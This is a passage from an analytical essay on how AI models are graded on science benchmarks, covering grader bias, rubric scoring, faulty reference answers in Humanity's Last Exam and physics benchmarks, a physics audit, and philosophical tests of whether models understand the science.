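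A grader may also favour replies that resemble its own. GPT-5 marks FrontierScience, where it tied for first place and beat the newer GPT-5.1, which scored about 19%. Wang and colleagues call this surprising. Self-preference could explain it, but so could chance or GPT-5 being better at these tasks. The same concern applies to AstaBench, a set of tests of AI research assistants. The Allen Institute for AI's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 leads the category for carrying out a whole research project, and that a Claude model also judges that category. Having another company's model mark the same replies would help show whether self-preference affected either result.

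Answer length can also bias scores. A rubric with no penalties rewards a reply that mentions everything that might be relevant, since each extra item is another chance to meet a criterion. In the cervical cancer task, a model gains by listing all five antigens even if it can't tell which are the best targets. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* acknowledges that verbosity can affect standard rubric grading.

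Comparing scores across types of task is risky because some rubrics are stricter than others. GPT-Rosalind passed 71.1% of the time on scientific communication, a category of only nine tasks, and 14.8% of the time on tasks with numerical answers. The model may be much better at explaining than at calculating, but a criterion such as "notes a limitation of the model" is also easier to satisfy than one that requires a number within a narrow range. OpenAI accepts that stricter marking may account for some of the gap.

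Even an unbiased grader can be unreliable on single replies. Suppose a rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria and a reply meets 18 of them, a narrow pass at 72%. If the grader has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each criterion, it will fail this reply about 65% of the time. Errors are more likely to lower the score than raise it because the reply meets 18 criteria and misses only seven.

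Averaging over 750 tasks nearly eliminates the random part of these errors. The gaps between models shrink, as they do with answer matching. But a grader that makes the same kinds of mistake with every model can still rank the models correctly, even if it is often wrong about whether a given reply passes.

The BioTAQ results suggest that errors on single replies are large enough to matter. GPT-4.1's error of 0.12 equals three criteria out of 25, which could turn a true score of 62% into a pass or one of 80% into a fail. This is probably acceptable for choosing between models, but a safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model gave usable instructions for one dangerous procedure should have an expert read the reply.

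### Scoring steps and separate facts

Some tests mark each step of the working instead of the whole reply, which shows where the reasoning went wrong. The tester first has to decide how to treat steps that follow correctly from a mistake. Suppose a model answers the carrier question in four steps: it writes q² = 1/400, omits the square root and gets q = 0.0025, then calculates p = 0.9975 and 2pq ≈ 0.005. The model gets three out of four if each step only has to follow from the previous one, but one out of four if the result of each step has to be true.

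Scoring by steps can also penalise a valid method that the rubric's writer didn't think of. For example, a reply might find the share of carriers by subtracting the people with two normal copies and those with two harmful copies from the whole population: 1 − p² − q² = 1 − 0.9025 − 0.0025 = 0.095. A strict grader would withhold the two points for using 2pq. The problem is worse where many routes are possible, as in the synthesis-planning tasks mentioned earlier.

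Steps also differ greatly in difficulty. A FrontierScience rubric on waves in plasma gives one point for keeping only the first two terms of an infinite sum, which the question says is enough. It also gives one point for deriving the general equation for the waves' frequency, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

A rubric is good at catching omissions because it starts from what an expert thinks the reply should contain, but it misses false statements that no criterion covers. Atomic-fact scoring catches these by splitting the reply into short statements, checking each one and reporting the share that are true. If a reply to the carrier question makes four true statements and also falsely claims that carriers will develop cancer in old age, it scores 80%, whereas the rubric without penalties gave it full marks.

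Used alone, this method has the opposite weakness to a rubric, because a reply can score well by saying very little. A reply consisting only of "q is 0.05" would score 100%. Splitting a reply into separate statements can also remove context they need. "The share is 9.5%" is true of carriers but false of people with the disease, so the checker has to know which group the reply meant. Using both methods would check for omissions and false statements, but it would add a second set of automatic judgements that could be wrong.

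For some open-ended work, testers can avoid rubrics by creating a problem whose answer they already know. GeneBench-Pro does this for genetics and quantitative biology. OpenAI generates the data itself, so it knows what a correct analysis should find and can check the result with a fixed rule. The model still has to decide how to do the analysis, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 28.7% of the time at its highest reasoning level. This approach requires a checkable result, so it would not work for the question about the Alzheimer's antibody, where the standard is what experts consider a sound judgement.

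## How often are the questions or reference answers wrong?

OpenAI knows the right answers to GeneBench-Pro because it generated the data. For most benchmarks, an expert has to work out the reference answer, and experts make mistakes. Suppose the writer of the carrier question had forgotten the factor of two and given 19/400 as the answer. A model that replied 38/400 would be marked wrong, while a model that made the same mistake as the writer would be marked correct. A better grader wouldn't help, because it would still compare the reply with the wrong reference answer.

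### How wrong references cap a score

Let e be the share of questions whose reference answer is wrong, a the model's accuracy on the remaining questions, and m the share of wrong references that its answers happen to match. Then

score = a(1 − e) + me.

A model that is always right has a = 1 and m = 0, so it can score at most 1 − e. If 10% of the references are wrong, that maximum is 90%. A model that scores 94% on the same benchmark must have matched a wrong reference on at least 4% of the questions, either by repeating the writer's mistake or by having seen the answer in training.

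The ceiling on scores is less strict when a question is vague. If the question has two reasonable readings and the reference answer fits only one, a knowledgeable model may still pick that reading and get the mark.

Faulty reference answers can also harm training. Ansari and colleagues point out that developers who train models to score well on questions with such answers risk penalising correct reasoning.

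### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to replace tests like MMLU and GPQA, which had become too easy. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. About a quarter are multiple choice and the rest have short answers.

For Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers sent a submitted question to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this filter. The filter selects hard questions, but it also selects questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. If 4% of the submissions had wrong reference answers and all of these passed the filter, they would have made up about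 2,800 of the 13,000, or 22%.

The reviewers then had to find the errors. All had graduate degrees, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes per question and didn't have to check the answer fully. The organisers also ran a bug bounty until March 2025 and removed the errors that participants correctly reported.

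Many errors seem to have survived. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published a check of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using one of its own agents and some independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

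An answer that conflicts with a published paper isn't necessarily wrong, since the paper may be mistaken or the agent may have misread it. In a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the exam's maintainers reported their own check of a health-focused subset, which put the rate of expert disagreement at 18%. The rate was 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they consider closer to FutureHouse's method. Some of the difference between 18% and 30% therefore comes from how many experts have to object.

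Taken at face value, the two estimates imply maximum scores of 82% and 70% on the questions they cover. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the whole exam is 54.8%, so the leading model may still have a lot to learn, but it is closer to the highest achievable score than a comparison with 100% suggests.

Several groups have since released cleaned versions. FutureHouse published a vetted set of biology and chemistry questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba checked and revised the exam in *HLE-Verified* and, according to Ansari and colleagues, found that scores rose substantially after correction. The maintainers now offer HLE-Rolling, which they update with feedback from outside experts. They intend it for use once models reach what they call the "noise ceiling" of the original.

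Artificial Analysis includes HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, in its main index. Scores on this set are hard to compare with scores on the original exam, partly because 272 of its questions include images, while Artificial Analysis ran the original on text-only questions. HLE-Rolling scores are also hard to compare with the original ones, because the maintainers replaced some easy questions with harder ones while removing errors. A change in a model's score between versions therefore doesn't show how much the errors had lowered it.

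### The Yale-led physics audit

A September 2026 audit by Ansari and colleagues separates these effects better because it records why each answer was marked wrong. It covers only text questions with a definite final answer, taken from six physics benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and exams or contain problems of similar difficulty. HLE-Physics (the physics part of HLE), CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of condensed matter, such as solids and magnets) and CritPt contain original questions written by specialists.

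GPT-5.6 Sol answered the questions. For each case, a physicist first checked the question and the reference answer. If either was faulty, the case counted as a benchmark error, whatever the model had answered. Otherwise, the physicist classified it as a grader error or a model error.

| Benchmark | Questions covered | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
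| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | not available | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | not available | 5 |
| Total | 608 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Of the 308 cases, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% were grader errors and 6% were the model's mistakes. Most of the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based checkers like the one that rejected the correct rope tension.

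The total combines two kinds of audit. On the first four benchmarks, reviewers saw only the 250 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had been rejected, and 238 of those rejections were not due to errors by the model. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers examined questions whether or not the model's answers had been rejected, so the faults they found did not necessarily lower its score.

Faulty questions and reference answers are common in the benchmarks that specialists wrote. They affect at least 43% of HLE-Physics, 60% of CMT-Benchmark and 38% of the CritPt problems reviewed. CritPt's problems took an average of more than 40 hours of expert work each, so haste can't fully explain the faults.

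However, these percentages shouldn't be used directly in the ceiling formula, because a faulty question can still have a correct reference answer. If all 30 faulty CMT-Benchmark questions had wrong references, a model that was always right could score only 40%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61% before any corrections. It presumably got many of the extra marks on incomplete questions whose intended meaning it could guess.

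### What was wrong, and how experts repaired it

Some wrong reference answers can be spotted with little physics. One HLE question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is an angle between two stars. A cosine is never more than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, but the reference answer is −√2. The question's author had the right algebra but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct value, 2 − √2.

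Other questions leave out information needed to answer them. A PRISM-Physics problem asks how long an electron takes to travel from emission to detection, but gives no distance, speed or time. The options are 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds, and the reference is 33. The model replied that the question couldn't be answered, and was marked wrong.

The CritPt question mentioned earlier, about the energy of interacting spins, shows what a repair looks like. It concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which the direction of each link between neighbouring spins decides which components of the spins interact. The original question sets the three coupling strengths, J_x, J_y and J_z, to 1 on a small lattice. It asks how many lowest-energy states there are, how many of these belong to a particular class, and what their energy is to three decimal places. The reviewer left all of that unchanged and added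 the formula for the energy:

H = −Σ σᵢˣσⱼˣ − Σ σᵢʸσⱼʸ − Σ σᵢᶻσⱼᶻ,

where each sum runs over links in one of the three directions and σ stands for the Pauli matrices. This rules out the convention that uses spin operators and makes every energy a quarter as large. The number of lowest-energy states is the same either way, but CritPt requires every part of an answer to be right. Before the repair, a model that chose spin operators could therefore do all the physics correctly and score nothing.

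Repairing a question can also change its correct answer. One CMT-Benchmark question asks which of four statements about a quantum Ising model, a system of spins in magnetic fields, are true. The reference answer was (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6 Sol chose (a) and (b). The reviewer found that the answer depended on unstated assumptions, such as the number of dimensions and whether one of the fields was zero. Once these were added, the correct answer became (a), (b) and (c), and the model gave that answer. Ansari and colleagues write that their repairs didn't simplify the physics. That seems fair for the Kitaev question, but the repair made this one easier to interpret.

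### How much of the rise in scores is real?

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose on all six benchmarks after the audit. Each score is the average accuracy over four attempts (mean@4), except the original CritPt score, which Artificial Analysis averaged over five. The last two columns show each score multiplied by the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Answers accepted before | Answers accepted after |
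|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 26.5 of 100 | 78.5 of 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 13.0 of 100 | 70.0 of 74 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 83.0 of 100 | 75.5 of 82 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 95.5 of 202 | 91.3 of 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30.5 of 50 | 42.8 of 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 22.6 of 70 | 47.3 of 54 |

When a language-model grader replaced the rule-based checkers on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the number of accepted answers rose sharply, even though there were fewer questions. The old checkers had also distorted the comparison between models. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 points on PHYBench. Afterwards, those two and Claude Fable 5 scored within three points of one another.

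On **HLE-Physics**, by contrast, the model's score rose because the auditors removed 86 questions, even though slightly fewer of its answers were accepted than before the audit. If the auditors had repaired those questions instead, its score on the full 202 could have been anywhere from 45%, if it answered none of the repaired questions correctly, to 88%, if it answered all of them correctly.

CMT-Benchmark provides better evidence of a real gain, because its auditors repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions and used the same grader before and after. The grader accepted about 12 more of the model's answers on nearly the same questions. Even if the model got all 20 unrepaired questions right every time, it must have answered at least 78% of the repaired ones correctly. A similar success rate on the questions removed from HLE-Physics would give a score of about 78% on all 202, close to the published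 score. This argument is rough because the two benchmarks cover different topics and some of the HLE questions may be impossible to repair.

The corrected CMT-Benchmark answers depend heavily on individual judgement. Only one specialist reviewed each problem, and was asked to outline an approach before reading the reference solution. Reviewers could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves. If a reviewer missed an error in an AI-assisted derivation, the new reference could contain the same mistake as the model's answer.

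On **CritPt**, repairing the questions made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the original wording when marked against the auditors' own reference answers, which is about 46 accepted answers out of 56. It got about 47 after the auditors repaired 19 questions and dropped two, so nearly all of the rise from 32.3% must have another cause.

Ansari and colleagues suspect the original grading, but access to tools could also be the cause. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol with tools switched on in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whereas Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* describes running the original problems without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use such tools. Many of the problems involve heavy calculation, so running code could help a lot. Nobody has published a comparison that changes only the grader or only the tools.

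CritPt's developers have since released a revised dataset, CritPt v2, which Artificial Analysis runs with a code-execution tool. At launch, seven leading models solved the same 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts, so each scored at least 43%. The highest score on the original version is 35.7%, from Claude Fable 5.2. This is again consistent with the original scores being too low, but v2 changed both the questions and the tools, so the revised questions may not explain the whole increase. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40 problems in its main index.

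Ansari and colleagues describe a separate audit in which Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on the corrected version over 16 attempts. Anthropic makes that model and has an interest in a high score, but the result is close to the Yale-led team's.

### The bias from checking only rejected answers

On HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the reviewers didn't check answers that the original grader had accepted. For example, the reference answer to the carrier question, 19/400, omits a factor of two. If the model answers 38/400, the grader rejects it, a reviewer finds the faulty reference, and the question is removed. If the model makes the same mistake as the reference, the grader accepts 19/400, and the question stays in the corrected benchmark with the model's wrong answer counted as correct.

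Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound questions and 20 with wrong references. A model answers 60 of the sound questions correctly and matches five of the wrong references, so it scores 65%. The auditors review only the 35 answers marked wrong and remove 15 faulty questions. The corrected score is 65/85, or 76%, although the model's accuracy on the sound questions is 60/80, or 75%. This bias is small, but it grows if the model has memorised the references. If the model matches 15 of the 20 wrong references, for example, the corrected score is 75/95, or 79%.

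The audit method also affects which questions remain. For HLE-Physics, the auditors first gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 questions, and it had an answer accepted on 104. The audit kept those 104 questions and just 12 others, so 90% of the retained set were questions the model had already got right. The corrected score of 78.7% comes from new attempts, so it shows how consistently the model can answer a set of questions that it had mostly got right before.

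Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often answered a removed question correctly when the reference answer was wrong, so they were not simply discarding its failures. The question about the stars is an example. They don't report how often this happened, and they acknowledge that the scores before and after come from different questions. They also accept that the CMT-Benchmark and CritPt repairs required judgement and that a corrected score for all 70 CritPt problems has not been measured.

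Choosing which questions to audit based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures may also favour Sol over other models. If Sol matched a faulty reference and Claude Fable 5 didn't, the question stayed in and counted against Fable 5. The two models were almost level on HLE-Physics before the audit, and Sol was three points ahead afterwards. With only 116 questions, that could easily be chance.

### How far the reviewers agreed

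The reviewers for these four benchmarks were physics PhD students. Two of them labelled 196 of the 250 rejected answers and gave the same label to 140 (71%). In 34 of the other 56 cases, one reviewer blamed the question or its reference answer and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. They therefore agreed on whether the model was at fault in 174 cases (89%).

That sounds reassuring, but reviewers rarely blamed the model, so chance agreement is high. Only 12 of the 250 cases ended up as model errors, which means that both reviewers can have blamed the model at most 12 times. Adding the 22 cases where just one of them did gives at most 46 such labels out of 392, a rate of 11.7%. At that rate, chance agreement is about 0.79 and Scott's π is

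(0.888 − 0.793) / (1 − 0.793) ≈ 0.46.

π would be even lower if there were fewer cases of joint blame. The reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which could have pushed both towards the same label.

A third review settled every disagreement. For 13 HLE-Physics questions, the first two reviews differed on whether the benchmark or the model was wrong. If all 13 had been put back in the benchmark and counted as model errors, the model's corrected score would have been about 71% instead of 78.7%. The overall finding would still hold, but a difference of several points between two models might not.

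### Other corrected benchmarks

Researchers had found similar problems before. MMLU-Redux (2025) re-annotated questions from MMLU. Experts curated SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to remove faulty tasks, but later audits of software-engineering benchmarks found more defects, so one round of checking may not be enough.

SciCode-Verified (2026) is the closest parallel to the physics audit. It corrects SciCode, a set of programming problems from 16 scientific fields. Ansari and colleagues cite it as another case where scores rose substantially after experts fixed the materials.

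A newly written test also suggests that the old physics scores were misleading. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra scored no higher on the original CritPt than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 32%. In *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026), Astra, working in Codex, scored 98% on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. TheoPhysEval may be easier than CritPt, and Astra could search the literature and run code. But if 49 of its 50 final answers matched the references, at most one reference can be wrong, unless Astra made the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference.

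## Does a correct answer show that the model understands the science?

Suppose the carrier question is sound, the grader is accurate, and a model answers 38/400. The model has earned the mark, but it may have worked the answer out from the genetics, recalled it from a web page, or followed a rule that happens to work for these numbers. Philosophers of science disagree about what understanding is, and which of these would count depends on the definition.

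### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it in a way that fits the evidence, is internally consistent, and rests on a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For example, somebody who understands the Hardy-Weinberg formula can see that if the disease became ten times rarer, the share of carriers would fall by much less. Because the disease rate is q², dividing it by ten divides q by only about three, and the share of carriers falls by about the same factor, from 9.5% to 3.1%.

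Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, turned this account into a plan for testing people and machines alike. (De Regt is one of the authors.) They treat understanding as a matter of degree and measure it with three kinds of question, which for the carrier example might be:

- **What-questions** ask for information. What share of the population has two copies of the allele?
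- **Why-questions** ask for an explanation. Why are there 38 times as many carriers as people with the disease?
- **W-questions** ask what would change if circumstances were different. What would happen to both groups if people usually married their cousins?

The answer to the last question is more affected people and fewer carriers, because a child of relatives is more likely to inherit the same variant from both parents. If everybody's parents were first cousins, the affected share would rise from 0.25% to about 0.55%, and the carrier share would fall from 9.5% to 8.9%. A model that only applies the formula 2pq will miss this, because the formula holds only when people choose partners at random.

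W-questions matter most on this account because they test whether someone knows when an explanation applies. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) builds on the same idea. It credits Kuorikoski and Ylikoski with the view that an agent's understanding is deeper when it can answer a wider range of what-if questions and answer them more accurately.

If understanding is an ability, a test of answers measures it directly, and the only problem is sampling. One correct answer to the carrier question is a very small sample. A few hundred varied w-questions about population genetics would be a good sample, and a model that answered them all correctly would understand population genetics to that degree, regardless of how it produced the answers.

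The best argument for this view is that we already judge people this way. Examiners assess students' understanding from their answers, and a student's feeling of having understood counts for little if those answers are wrong. Barman and colleagues add that there is no obvious reason why only one kind of mechanism could support understanding. They also reject the idea that understanding is just a stock of true beliefs, since scientists gain understanding from idealised models that are strictly false. The Hardy-Weinberg model, for example, assumes an infinitely large population.

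A more demanding test is whether a model can teach what it understands. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a machine teach a human student and a referee then question both. The machine passes if the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail because of a poor student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong would pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions, and test the teacher separately. The separate test is necessary because a good textbook would also raise the student's score.

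### Understanding as internal organisation

Other philosophers and scientists think understanding depends on how knowledge is organised inside the system. In one version of this view, understanding a subject means having a compact core of information from which one can work out the rest. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) emphasises concepts, and describes the understanding that people seek as needing little data and relying on simple models with clear causes. It also mentions a long-standing complaint that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate effectively without giving them conceptual understanding. If that complaint makes sense, understanding must involve more than the ability to produce right answers.

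On this view, answers are only indirect evidence. The strongest argument for this view is that two systems can agree on every question anyone has asked and still differ on the next one. *The Debate Over Understanding* gives the example of BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. BERT had relied on accidental patterns in the questions that human test-takers would not normally notice.

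A defender of the ability view can reply that BERT lacked the ability and that a better test would have revealed this. That seems right about BERT, but it makes the claim of understanding depend on tests nobody has run yet. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) describes an imaginary chatbot that passes every possible benchmark. If understanding is defined by performance, the chatbot understands. In practice, researchers tend to change the benchmark once a machine passes it, as they did with chess, which had served as a proxy for understanding for nearly 50 years. They may be unfairly raising the standard, or they may have learned that chess was a worse proxy than people had thought.

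Some of the disagreement may be about what "understanding" means. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, distinguishes grasping how the parts of a subject fit together from being able to use it, and a model could have more of one than the other. But the argument from human exams has a gap. We trust exams partly because we know how people tend to go wrong. If a student can explain why carriers outnumber patients, experience suggests that they can also handle a new disease rate. We have much less experience with language models, and their mistakes may follow different patterns.

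### Memory, familiar patterns and luck

Whichever account is right, a test is more informative if it rules out shortcuts to the answer. Most obviously, the model may have seen the question and answer in training, which researchers call contamination. The best way to prevent this is to use unpublished questions. Ansari and colleagues give more weight to physics benchmarks with original questions than to those that draw on public exercises, because they expect less contamination. Original questions can still leak once they are online. CritPt gives better protection because its official answers are private, and GPT-5.6 Sol still solved most of the repaired problems. Memorisation is even less likely to explain GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on TheoPhysEval's unpublished problems.

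Changing the numbers in a published question takes less work and rules out a memorised answer, but a model could still follow a memorised routine. It could learn to take the square root of the disease rate, subtract that root from one, multiply the two results and double the product, without knowing what any of the numbers stand for.

To catch this, the tester has to change a premise so that the routine no longer works. Suppose the cancer allele is completely dominant, so one copy is enough to cause the disease. The question is still what share of people carry the allele but should not expect to develop the cancer, but the answer is now zero and requires no calculation. A model that replies with a value of 2pq has answered the familiar version of the question.

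A model can reach a correct answer by guessing, or by using a wrong rule that happens to give the right result for that question. Repeating the question helps detect guessing, since a model that guesses at random among four options has only a 1 in 256 chance of being right four times in a row. But a model with a wrong rule can be right every time. For example, a model might calculate the share of carriers of a recessive disease as q, the frequency of the disease allele, when the correct formula is 2q(1 − q). If the disease rate is 1/4, then q is 1/2 and both formulas give 1/2. A disease rate of 1/400 would reveal the error, because the wrong rule gives 5% instead of 9.5%.

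### Explaining a concept and then using it

Another check is to ask the model for an explanation and then test whether it can apply that explanation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) is built around this check and starts from a gap in the argument that correct exam answers show understanding.

Their framework treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. People can misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, which form a set F_h together with the correct one. Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

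if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. This doesn't follow for a language model, because its misunderstandings may lie outside F_h. Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, when a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept.

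One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model first had to define a concept, then judge whether examples fitted it, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table gives results only for concepts the model had defined correctly.

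| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that a reported rate of 1 would mean chance, since guessing would be right half the time. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three reported figures. But according to the study, only the classification values were scaled, so the post's figure of 20% for the other two tasks is probably too low.

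In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. The model seems to apply the concept unreliably rather than consistently misunderstand it. To measure this inconsistency, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini did so in about 1.5%.

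The LessWrong post makes two good objections. The first is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition is a doubtful keystone even for people. The second is that nobody gave the same tasks to a human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the first objection with a simulation in which models passed the keystone only if they also classified several examples correctly. This requirement improved the models' later performance only modestly. The second objection still holds. The researchers argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they have no human error rate to compare with the 28% and 40%.

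The seven models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all released by early 2025. The study is good evidence about models from that period, but the best GPQA Diamond scores are now nearly double GPT-4o's, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

The closest later result is about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify a character's mental state with how well they use it to predict or judge behaviour. On the SimpleToM test, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. A Llama model identified 99.4% of the mental states but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On another test, OpenToM, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on part of a third, a Qwen model did better at the applied task. Gaps between stating and using a concept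 still exist, but their size depends heavily on the model and the test.

Neither study covers natural science, though the same design would be easy to use there. A tester could ask a model to define Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium and then show it a sample of 100 people, of whom 85 have no copies of an allele, 10 have one and 5 have two. There are 20 copies among 200 alleles, so q = 0.1, and the expected counts at equilibrium are 81, 18 and 1. A model that can define the concept should be able to identify that the sample has too few people with one copy and correct the numbers without changing q.

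### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated attempts with altered questions. Its benchmark uses everyday tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a rule for rearranging letters, rather than scientific ones. Each of its 136 question families has an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

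The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models. They used the number of correct answers to calculate the probability that four attempts drawn from the six would all be right. For a question answered correctly five times, that probability is 5/15, or one in three. A family's score is the product of these probabilities for its four questions. A model that is right every time on three questions and five times out of six on the fourth therefore has an ordinary accuracy of 23/24, or 96%, but a family score of 33%.

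| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all four attempts at a question | Right on all 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models average 86% on the strictest measure, which counts a question as correct only if all 16 attempts are right. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 attempts right 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The models' actual average is much higher because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fails almost every time on about 2% of the questions (roughly 11 of the 544) and is almost always right on the rest.

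Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying capability, because in nearly every family they get at least one of 16 attempts right. This standard is generous, since one success on an easier variant is enough. The distribution of failures is better evidence for the conclusion. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers, so a general inability to reason about space does not explain the failures.

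Most of the errors have little to do with understanding in the philosophers' sense. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning didn't help much with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose by only 3 points on visual tasks, compared with 42 on mathematical and algorithmic ones. A model that misreads a graph may still understand what the correct reading would mean, but that doesn't help a scientist who relies on its reading.

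Two smaller groups of errors are more relevant to science. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise, as in the example of the dominant allele. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one. Small, fast models made most of these procedural mistakes. A language model assigned the causes, so the percentages are approximate, but a second model agreed on 84% of cases.

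The 86% is not a general rate of reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed in testing, and they filtered the variants similarly. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than four points.

It is also unclear whether people would do better. Four people answered each original question without calculators or other tools, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that made it into the benchmark. The top 12 models were all slightly more accurate on single attempts, although their scores included the variants. Nobody asked people to answer every variant four times, so there is no human figure to compare with 86%.

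The human results show that people and models find different things hard. Across 19 types of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and good at counting objects, where models were weak. At least for simple tasks, this supports the Potemkin study's premise that models don't fail where people do, so an examiner's experience of people is a poor guide to what else a model can do.

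### Physics questions that a strong model keeps missing

In their physics audit, Ansari and colleagues removed or repaired faulty questions, then examined GPT-5.6 Sol's scientific errors on the 45 questions, out of 462, that it answered correctly at most once in four attempts. The published scores imply that it never answered 26 of these correctly and answered the other 19 correctly once. They describe three recurring problems.

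Sometimes the model **answers a related question** instead of the one it was given. A question in quantum field theory asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams. All four attempts found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but reported the sum of their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. Physicists usually need the reciprocals because they divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, but the question didn't ask for them. On a question about interference in sodium light, all four attempts used the wavelength they had been told to leave out.

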